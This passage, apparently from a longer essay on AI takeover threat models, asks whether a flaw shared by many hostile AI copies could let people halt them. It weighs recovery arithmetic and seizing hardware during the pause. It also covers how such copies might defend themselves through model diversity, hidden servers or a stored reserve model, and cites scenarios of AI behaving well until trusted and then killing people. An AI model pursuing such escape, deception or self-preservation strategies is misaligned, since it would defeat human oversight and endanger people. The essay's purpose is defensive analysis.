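If *r* is the reach and *s* is the success rate among the copies reached, the fraction that survives is 1 − *rs*. The number of times the survivors must double to restore the population is

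log₂(1 / (1 − *rs*))

In this example the answer is 1.8. The table shows the results of stronger attacks.

| Reach | Success among those reached | Survivors out of a million | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 280,000 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 100% | 100,000 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 99% | 19,900 | 5.7 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 2,000 | 9.0 |

If each copy needed ten minutes (an invented figure) to start another, the survivors of the first attack would recover in about 20 minutes and those of the last in an hour and a half. A comment on the online talk *when does competition lead to recognisable values* calls this "zombie dynamics", because an AI that gains more chips gains more copies, which can go after still more chips. The new copies would lack the old ones' memories unless the population had saved them.

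The second row shows that an attack can affect only the copies it reaches. If the input reaches 90% of them, 100,000 copies remain unaffected even if it works every time.

Repeated attacks might help, depending on why some copies survived. If each attack reached a random 90% of the remaining copies, three attacks would leave about 22,000. If the same 100,000 copies were out of reach every time, perhaps because they had no outside connection, three attacks would leave about 107,000. Both figures assume the survivors neither rebuild nor block the input between attacks.

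Shulman gives an example of how little such losses might matter to a group of copies. Two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. This would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism made of copies could regard it as routine, since it could replace the dead copies after building new hardware from the spoils of war. A text that stops copies leaves their hardware intact, so recovery would be quicker. However, the attacker in Shulman's example has already destroyed its enemy, while hostile copies recovering from a shared flaw would still have people working against them.

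### Using the pause

A shared flaw is therefore most useful if people use the pause to take away what the copies need to recover. If people seized the machines of all 720,000 stopped copies, the remaining machines would have room for only 280,000 copies. Seizing half of those machines would leave room for 640,000. People could also run AI systems they trusted on the machines they seized. With 72% of the hardware, they could run about 2.6 times as many copies as the enemy, assuming that both sides' models needed the same amount of computing.

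Aschenbrenner thought computing power was unusually easy to restrict by physical means. If an AI began to seize power, the US Navy could stop chip shipments, and missiles could destroy data centres. Carlsmith answered that a trained model might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's computing power. It could buy or steal access to machines, hide them, or persuade people to provide them. Governments might also disagree about whether the danger justified an attack.

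A shared flaw would remove some of these obstacles for a short time. Copies that have stopped cannot move themselves elsewhere or talk guards out of entering a data centre. But the flaw would not help people find hidden machines. Governments would also have to settle their disagreements beforehand, because a 20-minute pause is too short for a debate.

Cancelling the copies' login credentials would probably be quickest, followed by cutting the power and then sending people to take the machines. This order assumes that people still control the login systems and power supplies.

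The CrowdStrike failure suggested that humans might not have to stop most of the copies. If 10,000 of a million copies ran security at the largest data centres, stopping that 1% could let people in.

### Diversity and its price

The copies could protect themselves by switching to several models. If the population were split equally among four models with no shared flaws, an input that worked on one of them would stop 18% of the population instead of 72%.

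In exchange, the copies would be less certain of one another's goals. A copy can learn something about another by examining itself, but this is less informative about a different model. Four models have six relationships between them, and ten models have 45. If each relationship had an independent 2% chance of breaking down during a conflict, the chance that all of them held would be 89% with four models and 40% with ten. (The 2% is invented, and a real coalition might survive a breakdown.)

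A model that left the coalition could also make a deal with humans. Readers discussed this in comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a post about a scenario in which superhuman AI takes over and kills almost everyone in 2030. Tom Davidson argued that a single AI faction siding with humans could expose all the others, and that humans could make credible offers because they have legal institutions. Another reader suggested that an AI might prefer getting 80% of future resources from humans to splitting them three ways with other AIs.

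Lukas Finnveden thought humans probably would not make such a generous offer, even if it would save them. He also doubted that people could tell which faction was being honest once the AIs were far more capable than humans. Thane Ruthenis considered the idea hopeless with a superintelligence, since humans could not verify or enforce the deal. If Finnveden and Ruthenis are right, diversity would pose little risk to very capable AIs. It would be riskier for AIs near human level, whose claims people could still check.

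Ideally, the copies would change their weights enough to remove the flaws while leaving their goals intact. This is much the same problem that human developers face when they try to give an AI the goals they intend. Fine-tuning the existing weights would seem safer, but many of the jailbreaks in Tan and colleagues' experiments still worked after fine-tuning.

Diversity may also arise without anyone planning it. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) observes that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced all the others. If AI populations developed in the same way, a uniform coalition might not stay uniform for long. But plankton have no central authority that can fill the ocean with copies of one organism. A reader of Christiano's *What failure looks like* suggested that different AIs might merge their goals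 and become clones to avoid the costs of coordination. Doing so could give them shared flaws they did not have before.

### A different model in reserve

A cheaper precaution is to keep a second model switched off in storage, where it would need almost no hardware and could not read a harmful text. If an attack stopped every running copy, a simple program could start the reserve model on the same machines, and the coalition would recover.

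A reserve model helps only if it and the main model fail separately. Dung and Mai make the same point about combining AI safety measures, since several layers of protection are much less useful if they tend to fail at the same time. If the reserve model has a 30% chance of being vulnerable to whatever input stops the main copies, the coalition would lose both models in three out of ten such attacks. That chance could be higher if the reserve model was distilled from the main one.

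The program that starts the reserve also has to detect a failure. It would detect a million copies going silent, but it might not react to an input that misled them while they appeared to work normally. And if the reserve model had different goals from the main copies, it might refuse to give the machines back. The main copies would have to trust it or limit its powers, and limiting them would make it less useful in an emergency.

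### Weaknesses that humans share

Humans share weaknesses too, and a hostile AI could look for them. In the scenario that Kokotajlo's readers were discussing, the AI secretly infects most of humanity with engineered diseases and then makes them lethal with a chemical spray. Many people may also be open to the same kinds of persuasion, especially if they get their information from the same few sources.

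People are genetically more varied than AI copies with the same weights, so a disease is less likely to affect all of them equally. But human populations recover far more slowly. If 28% of humanity survived an attack and the population then grew by 1% a year, returning to its former size would take about 128 years. A shared weakness can therefore do lasting harm to humans even if an equally severe one would only briefly delay AI copies.

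Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argued that people could make themselves much harder to kill. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested that better air quality could reduce transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18, so a disease that would otherwise spread from each infected person to 15 others would spread to only 0.83 on average and die out.

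Buterin saw three conditions for this kind of defence. Local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He therefore favoured varied sources of information and personal AI assistants loyal to their users. He did not discuss whether AI copies share flaws, but his proposals would make humanity less of a monoculture.

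Kokotajlo doubted that trustworthy assistants would exist in time. In the scenario, nobody has learned to make AIs loyal to people, and the companies with the best AIs buy up or defeat their competitors. Abram Demski added that the hostile AIs themselves would be developing the defensive technology, so they could fail to produce it or make it work badly. These objections are strong if every advanced AI belongs to the same coalition, but weaker if people have even one capable AI outside it, which could also help them search for flaws in the hostile copies.

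Buterin also thought that an AI might not attack if it expected a high probability of at least partial failure. A secret flaw could similarly deter hostile copies that suspected it existed but could not find it. Shulman's example suggests a limit to this, because a group of copies might accept losing 90% of its members. To deter such a group, people would have to threaten its hardware or its survival as a whole.

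### When society depends on the copies

A successful attack on hostile copies could also harm the people who carried it out. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a society that gives more and more of its work to AI systems. Some of these systems seek influence but behave well for as long as that helps them gain it. Eventually the society could no longer recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together.

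He expects the collapse to come when society is already vulnerable, for instance during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail after a local shock, and their failures make the disturbance larger. Other systems then face conditions unlike those they trained for and begin to fail as well. Frightened people make further mistakes. Systems that seek influence have less reason to cooperate with humans once they expect existing institutions to collapse.

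The texts in KILLBENCH stopped harmless agents too. If an attack on a shared flaw stopped harmless copies across a whole society, it might cause the shock that Christiano fears. The outcome would depend partly on which side could cope longer without the copies. If hospitals could manage without them for two days and people needed five to secure the main data centres, the attack might fail even if the exploit worked perfectly.

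People could prepare for a correlated failure by keeping staff who can run essential services by hand, or by using a different model for those services. Christiano thinks humans could hardly withstand such a failure without a large effort to reduce their dependence on machines that might fail, and he warns that the effort could be very expensive. A company that kept human operators it seldom needed would have higher costs than a competitor that did not. Governments might have to require or pay for such backups, as they do with reserves of fuel or medicine.

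Christiano also points out that society might never get a clear warning, because if people deal well with small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to show how dependent they have become. Planned shutdowns could reveal some of this dependence. For example, a city could switch off its AI systems for a day and record which services stopped working.

### From human level to far beyond it

Shared flaws matter most to Karnofsky's argument if AI systems are roughly as capable as people, because then their main advantage is their numbers. An attack that stopped 98% of a million copies would leave the equivalent of 20,000 skilled workers. The remaining copies would still be dangerous, but governments have defeated larger groups, and people would have a fair chance of understanding what the copies were doing.

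In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky described this stage as an opportunity for humans. If people could make a takeover very hard while AIs were near human level, they might get useful work from the AIs, and a few months of it could amount to millions of person-years. Some of that work could go into finding shared flaws and preparing to use them. But he also said that a hostile AI's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong until people had put it in charge of almost everything. In that case, there might be no conflict at the stage when shared flaws would help people most.

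If AI copies were more capable, fewer would need to survive an attack to remain a threat. If each copy could do the work of 10,000 people, the 2,000 copies left by the strongest attack in the table could do the work of 20 million, and even a single copy on a hidden server could be a serious threat. People would also probably depend on AI more by then, so a mass failure would harm them more.

Greater ability does not remove every weakness, as KataGo showed. But advanced copies could search for their own flaws, and would probably get better at this faster than people would. In the discovery model, this would reduce the chance that humans find a given flaw first.

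Buterin expects highly capable AI to favour defenders in ordinary computer security, because developers will be able to find nearly all serious bugs before releasing a program. He argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies could not write secure code for critical systems, superintelligence must be less powerful than the scenario assumes. Hostile copies could use the same methods to protect the software they run on. It is less clear that these methods could protect their weights, because a proof that a program follows its specification does not show that no input will ever mislead a model running inside it.

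Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) suggested that open development would make emulations safer if people could secure the computers that ran them, but might be more dangerous if computers were bound to remain insecure. Publishing an AI's weights would involve a similar trade-off. More people could look for flaws to use against hostile copies, but criminals could look for flaws in the copies people still relied on.

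Demski's main objection to Buterin was that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method of attack than any people can think of now. The same may be true of its defences. A plan to use a shared flaw depends on the copies not having anticipated it, which is less plausible as they become more capable than the people making the plan.
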